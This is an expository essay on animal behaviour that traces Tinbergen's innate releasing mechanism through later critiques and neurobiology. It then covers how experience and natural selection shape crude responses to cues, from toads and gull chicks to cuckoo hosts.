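Tinbergen inferred from behaviour alone that the nervous system contains an innate releasing mechanism linking sign stimuli to a response. From 1953 onward, critics within the study of behaviour undermined much of the surrounding theory. Also in 1953, a physiologist recording from frogs' eyes reported cells that seemed to respond selectively to flies. Later work on nerve cells supports part of Tinbergen's inference, but the mechanisms it has uncovered are less tidy than the one he imagined.

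### Lehrman and the word "innate"

The best-known attack came from the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman. He agreed that inexperienced animals often behave in the way typical of their species but, as Browne explains in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, he objected to the word "innate" as an explanation of how this behaviour develops. A fertilised egg contains no behaviour; behaviour develops through a long series of interactions between the growing animal and its surroundings. In every case studied closely, changing those surroundings could prevent normal development. Lehrman cited the psychologist Kuo, who thought that a chick's heartbeat makes its head bob inside the egg and that pecking is an after-effect of the bobbing.

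Beer (1964), in *Ethology*, gives the example of chimpanzees, which at a certain age are afraid of snakes and snake-like objects even if they have never met one. Chimpanzees that had been prevented from learning to see did not show this fear when they reached that age, so the response needs experience, though not experience of snakes.

In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), Lorenz replied by conceding that behaviour itself is never strictly innate, but he argued that the information behind it is. A young stickleback needs oxygen, food and light to develop its response to a rival's red belly, but none of these carries the information that rivals are red. Lorenz concluded that if a male reared alone still attacks things that are red underneath, that information must have come from natural selection.

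Lorenz's turkey example is better than the stickleback, given how male sticklebacks responded when others tested them with red dummies. A turkey hen with her first brood attacks anything that moves in the nest unless it makes the call of a turkey chick. Wolfgang and Margret Schleidt found that deaf hens killed all their own chicks soon after the chicks hatched. Hens with normal hearing mothered a stuffed animal if a small loudspeaker inside it played the call.

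Browne adds a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-western United States, male sticklebacks have been black for about 8,000 years. Females from this population still chose a red male over a black one five times out of six. They had no chance to learn that red males make good mates, so Lorenz would say that they inherited the information from ancestors whose mates were red. But a general attraction to red, like that of gull chicks, could also produce this choice.

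Beer called the information in Lorenz's new argument "little more than a blank cheque". Saying that a response contains information from natural selection explains why it suits the animal's surroundings, but not how an embryo develops a nervous system that responds this way. Lehrman was asking about development and Lorenz about adaptation, which is partly why neither could persuade the other. Kohn (2024), in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*, describes the same division between Lorenz and Lehrman's supervisor, T. C. Schneirla, at a conference the year after Lehrman's attack.

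Tinbergen conceded more than Lorenz did and came to accept "innate" only for differences between animals, as when two species reared in the same way behave differently. Lorenz answered that it would be at least as sensible to apply the word to similarities between animals reared differently. For example, mallard drakes perform a courtship display called the grunt-whistle in almost the same way no matter who raises them. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* concludes that Lorenz never abandoned his sharp division between innate and learned.

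After the dispute, researchers continued to rear animals without a particular experience, but they drew a narrower conclusion from the results. Such an experiment can show that a response develops without the missing experience, but other experiences may still have contributed.

### Energy that nerves don't store

Lorenz also had to explain why an animal responds to a cue at one time and ignores it at another. In his model, energy for each instinctive act builds up inside the animal like water in a tank, and the sign stimulus opens a valve. Performing the act empties the tank. If the valve stays closed long enough, the tank overflows and the animal performs the act without any stimulus.

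The British ethologist Robert Hinde criticised this model in a series of papers from 1956. No known property of nerve cells would let impulses pile up behind a valve. The model also implies that different measures of a response should rise and fall together, because they all depend on the level in one tank, but Hinde found that the frequency, speed and strength of a response often agreed rather poorly.

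Hinde also studied how chaffinches gradually stop mobbing when they repeatedly meet the same stimulus. To explain this, he needed separate effects lasting seconds, minutes and weeks, some of which strengthened the response while others weakened it. If motivation worked like fluid in a tank, the response would simply run down and then recover.

Another difficulty was that many activities end when the animal reaches a particular situation, whether or not it has used anything up. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt showed how important such feedback can be by rotating a fly's head 180 degrees and gluing it in place, so that its left and right eyes swapped sides. Whenever the fly moved, it spun in small circles until it was exhausted. They explained that a fly compares the movement it sees with the movement its own turning should produce and corrects any difference, but with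 its eyes swapped, each correction made the difference larger.

Some ethologists had already tried to drop the idea of energy. A 1949 conference in Cambridge recommended speaking of an animal's readiness to perform an act in a given situation, without committing to a cause. This is harmless as a description, but Beer noticed that researchers soon used it as an explanation. They saw that a tern often approached its nest, inferred that it had a strong tendency to do so, and then said that it approached because the tendency was strong.

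Tinbergen largely accepted the criticism of the energy model. Lorenz kept the tank in his model, but in a later version external stimuli help to fill it instead of opening the valve. This change answered Hinde's objection that there was no good reason to separate stimuli that arouse an animal from those that release its behaviour. It also brought the model close to Tinbergen's sum of motivation and external features. Tinbergen's sum remained useful because it assumes only that motivation varies, not that energy is stored.

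### From fixed to modal

In 1968 the ethologist George Barlow proposed replacing the term "fixed action pattern" with "modal action pattern". The mode is the most common value in a set of measurements, so the new term describes a movement that has a recognisable typical form but can vary between performances. Barlow (1977), in *How Animals Communicate*, explains that "fixed" implied more uniformity than most animals show. The old term had also become attached to several of Lorenz's claims, though a movement could fit one without fitting the others. Lorenz had claimed, among other things, that the pattern runs to its end without further guidance from the surroundings, occurs spontaneously if nothing triggers it for long enough, and owes little to experience.

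Barlow measured variability as the standard deviation divided by the mean. A display that lasts one second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, has a variability of 20 per cent. By this measure, the durations of duck displays in an early film study were about as variable as other biological measurements. Researchers had taken the study as proof that the displays were fixed because the durations differed by only small fractions of a second, but the displays were also very short.

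Most of the movements that Barlow tabulated varied in duration by very roughly 15 to 35 per cent, but some were far more regular. The strut of the sage grouse varied by only about 2 per cent, and the last part of one lizard's push-up display varied too little for the film to detect. These figures often combine measurements from several animals, which exaggerates how much each animal varies. In one population of lizards, an estimated 98 per cent of the variation was between individuals.

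Lorenz answered some of this evidence by separating the core of a movement from the steering that adapts it to the situation. He expected most of the variation to come from the steering. When a goose rolls an egg, for example, she draws her bill towards her chest while making small sideways movements that keep the egg from slipping away. The distinction works well for the goose, but it doesn't help with displays in which the order of the parts or the length of the pauses between them varies. Barlow kept the idea that behaviour contains recognisable units typical of a species, and treated Lorenz's other claims as hypotheses that hardly anyone had tested.

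Ruwet notes that the Groningen egg experiments were partly a test of the releasing mechanism. Their results did not fit the idea of a single lock opened by the right key, so Baerends divided the mechanism into stages. In his revised model, separate units assess each feature, and a later unit combines their outputs into a value for the whole object. Several responses could share the early stages but combine their outputs differently. The model also gave physiologists a better idea of what to look for, namely cells that respond to one feature of an egg or a worm and, further along, cells whose activity matches what the animal does.

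### Bug detectors

In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow, who is not the Barlow of the modal action pattern, found something like the first kind. He recorded from single cells in the frog's retina that send signals to the brain. Each responds to light in a small area of the visual field. Certain cells fired when a small spot appeared or disappeared in that area, but fired less when the spot was large enough to spread into the surrounding region. A fly a couple of inches away would be about the right size to fill the area. Barlow suggested that these cells were fly detectors and might do all the sorting a frog needs to feed, since frogs will snap at almost any small moving object.

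Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues took the idea further in 1959 in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They moved objects in front of the frog instead of flashing spots of light, and sorted the fibres from the eye into types according to what made them fire. One type responded best to a small dark object with a curved edge that entered its area and moved about intermittently. It did not respond to a change in lighting or to a moving colour photograph of the frog's habitat. A fly-sized object stuck to the photograph and moving with it also produced no response, but the fibre fired vigorously when the object moved relative to the photograph.

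They were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers", and the name "bug detector" stuck. The experiments showed that a good deal of selection takes place in the eye, before any signal reaches the brain. Lettvin and his colleagues did not show that the cells respond only to bugs, since a small dark disc worked perfectly well. They also recorded from immobilised frogs, so they could not observe whether a frog snapped when its bug detectors fired. (Philosophers later argued about whether the signal means "fly" or "small dark thing".)

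### The toad and the moving bar

From the 1960s, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the common toad, in which he could compare the activity of nerve cells with behaviour. A hungry toad that notices a worm turns towards it, approaches, fixes both eyes on it and snaps. Ewert put a toad in a glass container, moved cardboard dummies around it and counted how often it turned to follow them.

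His most important dummy was a thin black bar. When the bar moved along its own length, like a crawling worm, toads hunted it. When it moved at right angles to its length, they stopped hunting it and often froze or crouched. This was true of a bar 2.5 millimetres wide and 10 long, and of one 80 millimetres long. Each bar was the same size in both movements, so the toads were not simply sorting objects by size. Extending the dummy in the direction of movement made it more like prey, within limits, and extending it across that direction made it less so.

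The preference held across a range of speeds and contrasts, whichever direction the bar crossed the toad's view. Ewert had therefore identified a sign stimulus that is a relation between shape and movement, so it is impossible to tell from a still image of the bar whether it was prey.

Ewert then looked for cells that made the same distinction. The toad's retinal cells responded to small moving objects, as the frog's do, but they did not make the distinction, and if anything they fired more to the crosswise bar. Cells in the pretectum, a region in front of the midbrain, responded strongly to objects extended across the direction of movement. The cells that best matched the toad's behaviour were in the optic tectum, the main visual centre of the midbrain. One class, which Ewert labelled T5(2), fired more as the bar grew longer in the direction of movement and less as it grew longer across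 that direction.

Ewert proposed that moving objects in general excite the tectal cells, and that the pretectum inhibits them. In the following invented example, a cell's activity is its excitation minus its inhibition, and can't fall below zero.

| Dummy | Excitation | Inhibition | Activity | Activity without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar moving lengthwise | 12 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Same bar moving crosswise | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
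| Large square | 16 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

According to the last column, a toad whose pretectum no longer works should hunt all three dummies, and the large square most of all. When Ewert damaged the pretectum, toads did stop avoiding crosswise bars and large objects and began snapping at them, including the experimenter's hand. Their tectal cells also lost their selectivity. Removing the tectum itself stopped toads from hunting or avoiding anything they saw.

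Stimulation had the opposite effects. A weak current at one spot in the tectum made a freely moving toad turn towards the corresponding part of its visual field. Stronger stimulation could produce snapping, swallowing and mouth-wiping, even with no prey present. Current in the pretectum made toads crouch or turn away.

Ewert's *Neural correlates of key stimulus and releasing mechanism* also describes the anatomy. Stained cells in the tectum fell into three types, with branches in the layers where fibres from three types of retinal cell end. Their long fibres ran down to the hindbrain and spinal cord by three routes. These cells are therefore positioned to connect signals from the eye with hunting movements.

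This is close to what Tinbergen predicted, but Ewert found no cell that responded exclusively to one configuration. The T5(2) cells responded most strongly to worm-like movement, but also responded to other things. He concluded that different combinations of cells represent the same prey under different conditions, and that the selectivity comes from the connections between cells. Stimulating the tectum with a current excites many cells at once, and damaging the pretectum destroys many, so neither method can show how much one class of cell contributes.

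### Starting a hunt with one cell

Zebrafish larvae helped fill some of this gap because they are transparent, so experimenters can watch or control identified cells with light. A larva only a few days old hunts tiny swimming animals by turning both eyes inward, swimming up to the prey and capturing it. It will also start hunting a small moving dot on a screen. When experimenters recorded brain activity in partly restrained larvae watching such dots, they found a small visual area in the pretectum that responded specifically to the best imitation of prey. Destroying this area with a laser markedly reduced hunting.

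In 2019 Paride Antinucci, Isaac Bianco and colleagues reported a group of pretectal cells that became active when zebrafish larvae began to hunt. Stimulating just one of these cells could start a sustained hunting sequence with no prey in view. Destroying these cells made the larvae worse at catching prey. This is stronger evidence than the toad's response to an electrode, since the experimenters knew which cell they had switched on. But many such cells may be active together in an ordinary larva, so the result doesn't show that a single cell normally starts a hunt.

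Damage to the pretectum releases hunting in toads but reduces it in zebrafish. The pretectum contains many kinds of cell, and the experiments presumably affected different ones. Finding prey-related cells there in both animals therefore doesn't mean that toads and zebrafish share a mechanism.

Without training, mice run to a shelter or freeze when a dark disc expands overhead, as the image of a diving bird would. The superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum, responds to the disc and excites a deeper region called the dorsal periaqueductal grey. Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues found in 2018 that the connection between the two is weak and unreliable, so only strong, sustained activity in the colliculus activates the periaqueductal grey and starts an escape. Tinbergen's threshold might therefore be a physical property of this connection.

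In 2025, Felix Baier, Hopi Hoekstra, Karl Farrow and colleagues showed what evolution can change in such a circuit by comparing two closely related species of deer mice. One species lives in dense vegetation and usually runs from an expanding disc, while the other lives in the open and briefly freezes. The disc activated the superior colliculus in both. Artificially activating the periaqueductal grey made only the first species speed up, and suppressing it delayed that species' escape so that it resembled the second's. The species differ in how readily the cue leads to running, and this difference lies deeper in the brain than the cells that first respond to the disc.

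### What hunger and arousal change

In Tinbergen's sum, a cue could produce the same signal whether or not the animal is hungry, with hunger affecting the result only at the end. Experiments on zebrafish larvae suggest that hunger acts earlier. Larvae approach small moving objects and avoid large ones, but in 2016 Alessandro Filosa and colleagues showed that hungry larvae are more likely to approach objects that fed larvae would avoid. Hunger also made additional cells in the tectum respond to prey. Hungry and fed larvae therefore process the same object differently, through changes involving stress hormones and serotonin.

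Sexual arousal has a similar effect in male fruit flies. A courting male follows a female closely for minutes, and an aroused male will follow a moving dot in the same way. A group of neurons called P1 becomes active when he is aroused. In 2021 Tom Hindmarsh Sten, Vanessa Ruta and colleagues recorded from males as they pursued targets and found that arousal amplified the signals of visual cells that track small moving objects. The same dot produces a much weaker signal in a male that isn't courting, so an experimenter who tested only unaroused males would think the dot was a poor cue.

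A toad's response also depends on recent stimulation. Toads habituate to a dummy, as gull chicks do, and a different dummy may restore the response. Wang and Arbib (1991) describe a hierarchy of dummies, in which those higher up can revive a response that has faded to those lower down. Novelty alone would not produce this ranking, since each dummy is equally new after the other. The toad's brain must therefore still distinguish between shapes that no longer trigger any visible response.

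An animal's surroundings can change its response to the same cue. Mice that see the expanding disc run if there is a shelter nearby, but when Ruben Vale, Branco and colleagues tested them in an arena with no shelter, they mostly froze. If each releasing mechanism linked one sign stimulus to one response, the mice would need a different mechanism for each arena. A simpler explanation is that the circuit for detecting a threat feeds into several possible responses, and other information helps select between them.

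The evidence from these cells therefore supports a refined version of the releasing mechanism. Toads, fish and mice do have circuits that select a few features and can set off a whole response, as Tinbergen inferred. In zebrafish and mice these circuits work without any training on the particular cue, although experience may still affect their development. But Tinbergen was wrong to propose a separate mechanism for each response, with motivation acting on it from outside. The deer mouse species differ in how strongly a shared circuit drives running, and a search for a separate mechanism would have missed that difference.

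## Does experience correct innate responses to cues?

A herring gull chick will peck hard at a striped rod, but the rod never feeds it. If the chick learns from this, it may soon stop pecking. Animals can change the responses they are born with, so the results of a test can depend on what they had seen and done before it. Considering the birds' earlier experience changed the explanation of the famous hawk/goose experiment.

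### How gull chicks learn their parents

The laughing gull chicks Hailman studied preferred a model of their own species' head to a model of a herring gull's, but they may have learned this preference from being with their parents. Hailman thought a proper comparison of species would have to follow chicks through their whole development.

Hailman took up this question in a monograph, *The ontogeny of an instinct* (1967). Chicks aim their pecks better as they get older, either because they practise or because their nerves and muscles mature. Rearing chicks in the dark helps distinguish these causes, since a chick that can't see its target can't use its misses to correct its aim. Ross-Smith reports that even in dark-reared chicks, coordination improved until the age of three or four days. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from maturation, although practice may add to it.

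Experience has a clearer effect on what the chicks peck at. Hailman and later researchers used food to train laughing gull chicks to prefer a model of another species' head. Chicks normally get food from their own parents, so the same kind of learning should make them prefer heads like their parents'. That would explain the preference Hailman had found in the field. *How an Instinct is Learned*, his 1969 Scientific American article, says that the instinct is not fully developed at birth and that experience strongly affects its normal development.

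The field chicks may have learned their parents' appearance well enough for a small change to frighten them. When Hailman put white imitation food in the bill of the detailed laughing gull head, pecking fell to 1.9 pecks a minute, less than a tenth of the rate without the food. The chicks often turned away and tried to hide in a corner.

Ross-Smith describes other cases in which food, or the lack of it, changed a chick's response. A black-headed gull chick raised by kittiwakes, a different species of gull, had the pecking preferences of a kittiwake chick by its third day. Newly hatched black-headed gulls peck readily at a red bill, but the bill loses its effect if no food follows. Training also works better if the chick hears a recording of an adult's call while it sees a model. However, food can increase a chick's pecking at a model only if the chick already pecks at it at least occasionally.

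Chicks also change without any relevant experience. Franklin's gulls that had never seen a model responded less to flat heads at four days old than at hatching. An experimenter who showed chicks the same head every day without feeding them might mistake the effect of age for learning. A fair comparison needs inexperienced chicks of the same age. In one such experiment, laughing gulls five to six days old pecked much less at a head if they had seen it regularly without getting food. They may have learned to expect nothing from the head or just become used to it, and these explanations are hard to distinguish.

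Some preferences are harder to change. *Early-life diet does not affect preference for fish in herring gulls* describes experiments with rescued chicks that ate different diets in captivity. The chicks had no clear preference when they were very young, but nearly all of them later preferred fish, whatever their diet. They may have had nothing to correct, since fish is good food for a young gull and eating something else for a few weeks doesn't teach a chick that fish is bad.

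### The cichlid that courted a ball

Alfred Seitz, who proposed the rule of heterogeneous summation, found that experience can change one response to a cue and leave another unchanged. He studied a small African cichlid in which males and females look different, and Tinbergen describes the results in his 1948 review. Males fought quite crude dummies as long as they were flattened from side to side, glossy silver or blue, and marked with bright spots.

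Seitz also raised a male in isolation. Exactly the same features made it fight as made normal males fight, but it would court very simple objects, including a silvery ball. Normal males never courted a model, however closely it resembled a female.

Tinbergen concluded that the mechanism for fighting is innate and that learning changes the mechanism for courtship. A normal male presumably starts out willing to court a wide range of objects and becomes more selective as he meets other fish. This fits the evidence, but Tinbergen mentions only one isolated male. He may have courted the ball because he had gone so long without a partner, rather than because he hadn't learned what a female looks like. Researchers could check this by isolating an experienced male for a similar period and then offering him the ball.

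It is less obvious why the stimuli for fighting stayed the same, since normal males meet rivals as well as females. Perhaps, outside experiments with dummies, every flat, glossy, spotted thing a male meets really is another male, so experience gives him no reason to change how he responds to those features.

Learning can also work alongside a cue without replacing it. In the budgerigar, the patch of skin above the bill is blue in males and brown in females. Males attacked females whose patch an experimenter had painted blue, and courted males whose patch was painted brown. But a bird recognised its own repainted mate as soon as it heard the mate's voice, so the colour affected only how it treated strangers. By contrast, when the ornithologist G. K. Noble glued a male's black "moustache" onto the mate of a male flicker, an American woodpecker, the male attacked her vigorously. He accepted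 her again once Noble had removed it. Tinbergen wanted someone to repeat and extend this test.

### The hawk and the goose

In the spring of 1937, Tinbergen spent three months at Lorenz's home in Altenberg, Austria. They strung a rope between two tall trees and pulled cardboard birds along it, above Lorenz's hand-reared geese, ducks and turkeys. *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* (Burkhardt, 2008) describes the experiment and its long history since.

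The best-known dummy was a piece of cardboard with wings nearer one end than the other. It looked like a hawk, with a short neck and a long tail, when the end nearer the wings was in front, and like a goose when it moved the other way. Young turkeys gave many more alarm calls at the hawk than at the goose. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that turkeys had evolved an innate response to the shape of a predator.

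The geese and ducks did not make this distinction, as Lorenz reported in 1939. But in 1948 Tinbergen wrote that "many birds" escape from a short-necked shape, whatever its wings, tail or colour.

In 1955 three American psychologists, Jerry Hirsch, R. H. Lindley and E. C. Tolman, tried the experiment on white leghorn chickens. The chickens did not respond differently to the two shapes, and the psychologists declared the hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen replied that nobody can disprove a fact about one species by testing another, and that domestic birds often behave differently from their wild ancestors. Burkhardt considers this reply entirely valid. But it also counts against Tinbergen's own summary, which extended a result from turkeys to birds in general.

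Wolfgang Schleidt, the student of Lorenz who had worked with deaf turkey hens, repeated the experiment with turkeys and published the results in 1961. The birds were most alarmed by dummies that moved slowly for their size, as a soaring hawk does, regardless of shape. They also became less alarmed by any shape they saw repeatedly. Schleidt then tested five turkeys that he had raised in a windowless room and that had never seen anything fly overhead. They too initially showed no special fear of the hawk shape.

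His explanation was selective habituation. A young turkey at first fears anything that flies over it, then loses its fear of the shapes it sees often. In an invented example, its alarm at each shape starts at 10, and every harmless flight removes a fifth of what remains. After ten geese and one hawk, its alarm is about 1 for geese and 8 for hawks. The turkey now seems to recognize hawks when it has only become used to geese. Lorenz kept geese and ducks at Altenberg, so his turkeys had probably seen far more long-necked birds than hawks.

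Habituation may not explain the whole difference. In the early 1980s, Helmut Mueller and his colleagues measured the heart rates of inexperienced ducklings and domestic chicks, and found that they varied more under a hawk model than under a goose model. The chicks showed no obvious fear in their behaviour. A more variable heart rate could indicate attention rather than fear, but it suggests that birds that have seen neither shape respond to the two somewhat differently. Habituation could then enlarge a small innate difference.

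Schleidt returned to the experiments fifty years later, in *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011). The paper compares selective habituation with exposure therapy, in which people with a phobia repeatedly encounter what they fear without being harmed. It also discusses the hawk silhouettes that people stick on windows to keep songbirds from hitting the glass. Burkhardt writes that there is no evidence that they work. If selective habituation is right, they shouldn't work for long, because birds would learn to ignore a hawk that stays on the same window every day and never attacks.

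Habituation also lets a turkey learn about predators at little risk. Because it starts out afraid of everything, it can learn from the things that leave it alone, whereas a bird that had to learn fear from attacks would often die in the first one. The turkey does waste some time hiding from geese, and it may also get used to a hawk that passes often without attacking.

### Prey that stings

Toads snap at small moving objects, including insects that sting. In 1960, Jane and Lincoln Brower and Peter Westcott reported giving live bumblebees to toads. The toads ate them at first, but after a few stings they refused bumblebees on sight. They also refused robber flies, which look like bumblebees but have no sting. The toads kept their appetite for small moving things in general but learned an exception based on appearance, which could also protect harmless flies.

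Animals take much longer to learn some distinctions when a mistake does them little harm. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, chicks chose between two covered dishes. One carried a printed model of a fly and contained a mealworm, and the other carried a model of a wasp and was empty. A chick that chose the wasp missed the mealworm that time but suffered no other harm. The chicks had 16 choices a day, and those that learned took 7 to 11 days, or over a hundred choices, to choose the fly at least 13 times out of 16. A chick that guessed would reach that score on about one day in a hundred. Another 12 chicks never reached it.

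Part of the difficulty was that some chicks favoured the dish on one side, whatever was on the lid. Always choosing the same side still earned them a mealworm about half the time, which may have been enough to keep the habit going. The toads' mistakes hurt immediately, and they had no similar strategy that worked part of the time. Toads and chicks differ too much to compare their learning speeds directly, but a sting is clearly a stronger deterrent than an empty dish.

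### When does learning correct the response?

A simple model of learning helps to show what correction depends on. Let *V* be the strength of an animal's response to a cue, and let *r* be the value of what follows when it responds. After each encounter, the strength moves part of the way towards that value:

new *V* = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

Here *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that *V* starts at 10, the animal responds whenever *V* is above 4, and an imitation is worth nothing, so *r* is 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, successive encounters reduce *V* to 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3. The animal stops responding after five mistakes. (All the numbers are invented.)

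The result has to arrive soon enough for the animal to connect it with the cue. A toad that snaps at a bee gets stung at once, but a gull sitting on a wooden egg would have to wait weeks to find out that it won't hatch. Such a delay lowers the learning rate. If the rate falls to 0.02, the animal in the example needs 46 mistakes instead of five, and few gulls will make that many with wooden eggs.

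The animal also has to meet the imitation often enough and survive each time. If each mistake carries a 1 per cent risk of death, about 95 per cent of animals will survive five of them. If the risk is 30 per cent, only about 17 per cent will. Learning is then of little use to most individuals, although natural selection may still favour those that are wary from the start. A mistaken preference can also prevent the encounters that would correct it, as when a chick that has imprinted on people runs away from its mother.

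Finally, the animal has to be able to tell the imitation from the target. Suppose it can't, and that nine out of ten encounters are with the real thing, worth 10, and the tenth is with a worthless imitation. The learned value of responding then settles at around 9, far above the threshold, and more experience won't remove the response. The animal is better off this way, because if it stopped responding it would lose nine meals to avoid one mistake. If it can tell the two apart, it can learn a separate value for each and stop responding only to the imitation. The toads could do this with bumblebees, but not with the robber flies that resembled them.

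People are poor judges of which differences an animal can use. *Ejecting chick cheats*, a review of how birds detect foreign chicks in their nests, points out that earlier researchers judged the resemblance between host and foreign chicks by human eyesight. Some hosts reject foreign eggs based on the appearance of the blunt end and ignore the sharp end. A host that had learned what its own eggs look like could therefore overlook a difference that is obvious to us. Schleidt's deaf turkey hens are an extreme example because they could not hear their chicks' calls at all.

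Seitz's isolated male reached breeding condition without meeting a female, so experience had not narrowed what it would court, and it courted a ball. We don't know whether meeting females at that stage would have corrected this response. Sexual preferences in some birds become harder to change once the bird has courted, and the same could be true of this fish. Seitz could have tested this by putting the male with females for a few weeks and then offering him the ball again.

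## Why does natural selection settle for crude cues?

When learning can't correct a response, only natural selection can, and it has left many crude responses in place. Small songbirds raising a young cuckoo, for example, keep feeding it even when it is six times their own weight.

The usual explanation has three parts. First, selection acts only on situations that animals have met. A rule that fails with painted sticks does no harm where there are none, and Staddon used this reasoning to explain why gulls accept giant eggs. Second, recognising the target more precisely takes time and nerve tissue, and a more selective animal will sometimes turn away from the real thing. Third, selection can work only on variants that arise and can be inherited. A better rule may never have arisen, or may need more detail than a genome can specify.

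If this is right, a crude rule should persist when its mistakes are rare or do little harm, when a stricter rule would miss too many targets, or when no stricter rule was available. Biologists can measure how often mistakes happen and how much harm they do. Showing that no better rule was available is much harder, and that explanation will fit almost any animal whose behaviour looks foolish.

### When a stricter rule does worse

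Suppose an animal responds to everything with a certain cue. Of the things it meets with that cue, 98 per cent are real targets and 2 per cent are impostors. It gains 10 units from responding to a real target and loses 1 from responding to an impostor. Under this crude rule, it loses an average of 0.02 units per encounter to impostors. A stricter rule halves the false responses but misses 1 per cent of the real targets. The animal then loses 0.01 units to impostors and 0.098 to missed targets. The total of 0.108 is about five times the loss under the crude rule.

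If half the encounters are instead with impostors and each false response means a loss of 10, the crude rule loses an average of 5 per encounter. The stricter rule loses 2.5 to impostors and 0.05 to missed targets, a total of 2.55, or about half as much.

In general, the stricter rule is better when

*p* × *s* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *m* × *b*

Here *p* is the proportion of impostors, *s* is the share of false responses that the stricter rule prevents, *c* is the cost of each one, *m* is the share of real targets it misses, and *b* is the value of a target. With the figures above and a cost of 1, the stricter rule wins only if more than one encounter in six is with an impostor. With a cost of 10, one in fifty is enough. (Any extra time or nerve tissue that the stricter rule needs would raise both figures.)

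In the first case, the crude rule works better mainly because real targets are so common. Missing even 1 per cent of them does more harm than rejecting every impostor could prevent.

### What a reed warbler stands to lose

A similar calculation is possible for real birds. The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, meaning it lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves those birds to raise its young. The female removes one of the host's eggs and lays her own in its place. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest.

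Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, compares how many young reed warblers raise when they accept every egg and when they try to reject cuckoo eggs, which look much like their own. A warbler that accepts every egg raises four young if no cuckoo lays in its nest, and none if one does. A warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo's egg removes the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time and still loses the brood to the cuckoo. When it removes the right egg, it cracks half an egg of its own on average and raises 2.5 young. It therefore raises an average of 1.75 young in a nest with a cuckoo egg. In a nest without one, mistaken rejections reduce the average from 4 to about 3.6.

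If *p* is now the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg, the two strategies do equally well when

4(1 − *p*) = 1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.19. Below 19 per cent, warblers do better to accept. Cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of the nests at Davies's study sites in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, and the figure for Britain as a whole is about 6 per cent. The warblers accepted 97 per cent of model eggs that resembled their own.

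When Davies and Michael Brooke put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected such eggs 56 per cent of the time. The stuffed cuckoo did not make the eggs easier to recognise, so the birds must already have been able to tell them apart to some extent and used the sight of a cuckoo to decide how readily to reject them.

The warblers also adjusted over the years. As cuckoos became scarcer at one of the sites, the share of nests where warblers rejected an obviously foreign egg fell from 75 to 25 per cent in about a decade. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change.

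In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve developed a general theory of such decisions. An animal compares what it meets with an internal template and rejects anything that differs by more than a certain amount, called the acceptance threshold. If the host's eggs and the parasite's overlap in appearance, a stricter threshold makes the host accept fewer of the parasite's eggs but reject more of its own. Reeve predicted that the threshold should become stricter as impostors become more common or more harmful. Experiments with great reed warblers fit this prediction, according to *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020). The birds typically accepted a foreign egg that closely resembled their own, but rejected such eggs more often if they had already found an obviously foreign one in the nest.

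Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve's theory. Only 45 drew a hypothesis directly from it, and about four-fifths of those found what it predicted. That is good support, although most of these tests concerned one of Reeve's six models, in which an animal guards something such as a nest. In one test that failed, paper wasps whose nests contained a parasitic wasp were expected to become stricter towards intruders, but they accepted more intruders and also rejected more nestmates. Moving a threshold can't increase both errors, so the parasite may have interfered with the wasps' ability to recognise nestmates.

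Some hosts also use a cruder rule than the theory assumes. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe thrushes that reject brownish eggs more than blue-green ones, instead of judging how much an egg differs overall from their own. This rule could work well enough if the foreign eggs they meet are usually too brown.

### Slow to evolve, or better off accepting?

Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Dunnocks, which are among the favourite cuckoo hosts in Britain, lay plain turquoise eggs but accept the cuckoo's pale brown, spotted ones. Of the 58 cuckoo hosts tested, Davies classed 26 per cent as accepters. The figure was 53 per cent among 51 host species of American cowbirds, which are also brood parasites.

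One explanation is evolutionary lag: these hosts would do better to reject foreign eggs but haven't yet evolved to do so. The best evidence comes from the brown-headed cowbird, which spread across North America over the past two hundred years as people cleared the forests. Grassland and scrub birds have lived with it for much longer than forest birds, and they reject its eggs more often. Among these older hosts, the species that lose most to cowbirds also reject most often, but the newer forest hosts show no such relation, as we would expect if selection had only just begun to act on them.

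The other explanation is that accepting the foreign egg harms the host less than rejecting it would. Some small-billed hosts can't easily remove the cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so their only alternative is to abandon the nest. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the nests of magpies that throw out cuckoo eggs, and magpies that lose a nest this way become more likely to accept the eggs. Davies expects that some hosts have not yet evolved to reject foreign eggs and that others are better off accepting them.

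### Rejecting eggs but feeding chicks

Some hosts of the common cuckoo throw out odd eggs but accept the cuckoo chick, even though its mouth is much redder than those of their own young. It is puzzling that a bird can tell apart two similar eggs but not two such different chicks. Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), using a model in which hosts benefit from learning to recognise eggs but not chicks.

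Many hosts learn what their eggs look like when they first breed. If that clutch includes a cuckoo egg, the bird learns to accept cuckoo eggs as well as its own. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest by the time it is a few days old. If a bird learned what its chicks look like from a first brood with a cuckoo in it, it would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would later reject its own chicks.

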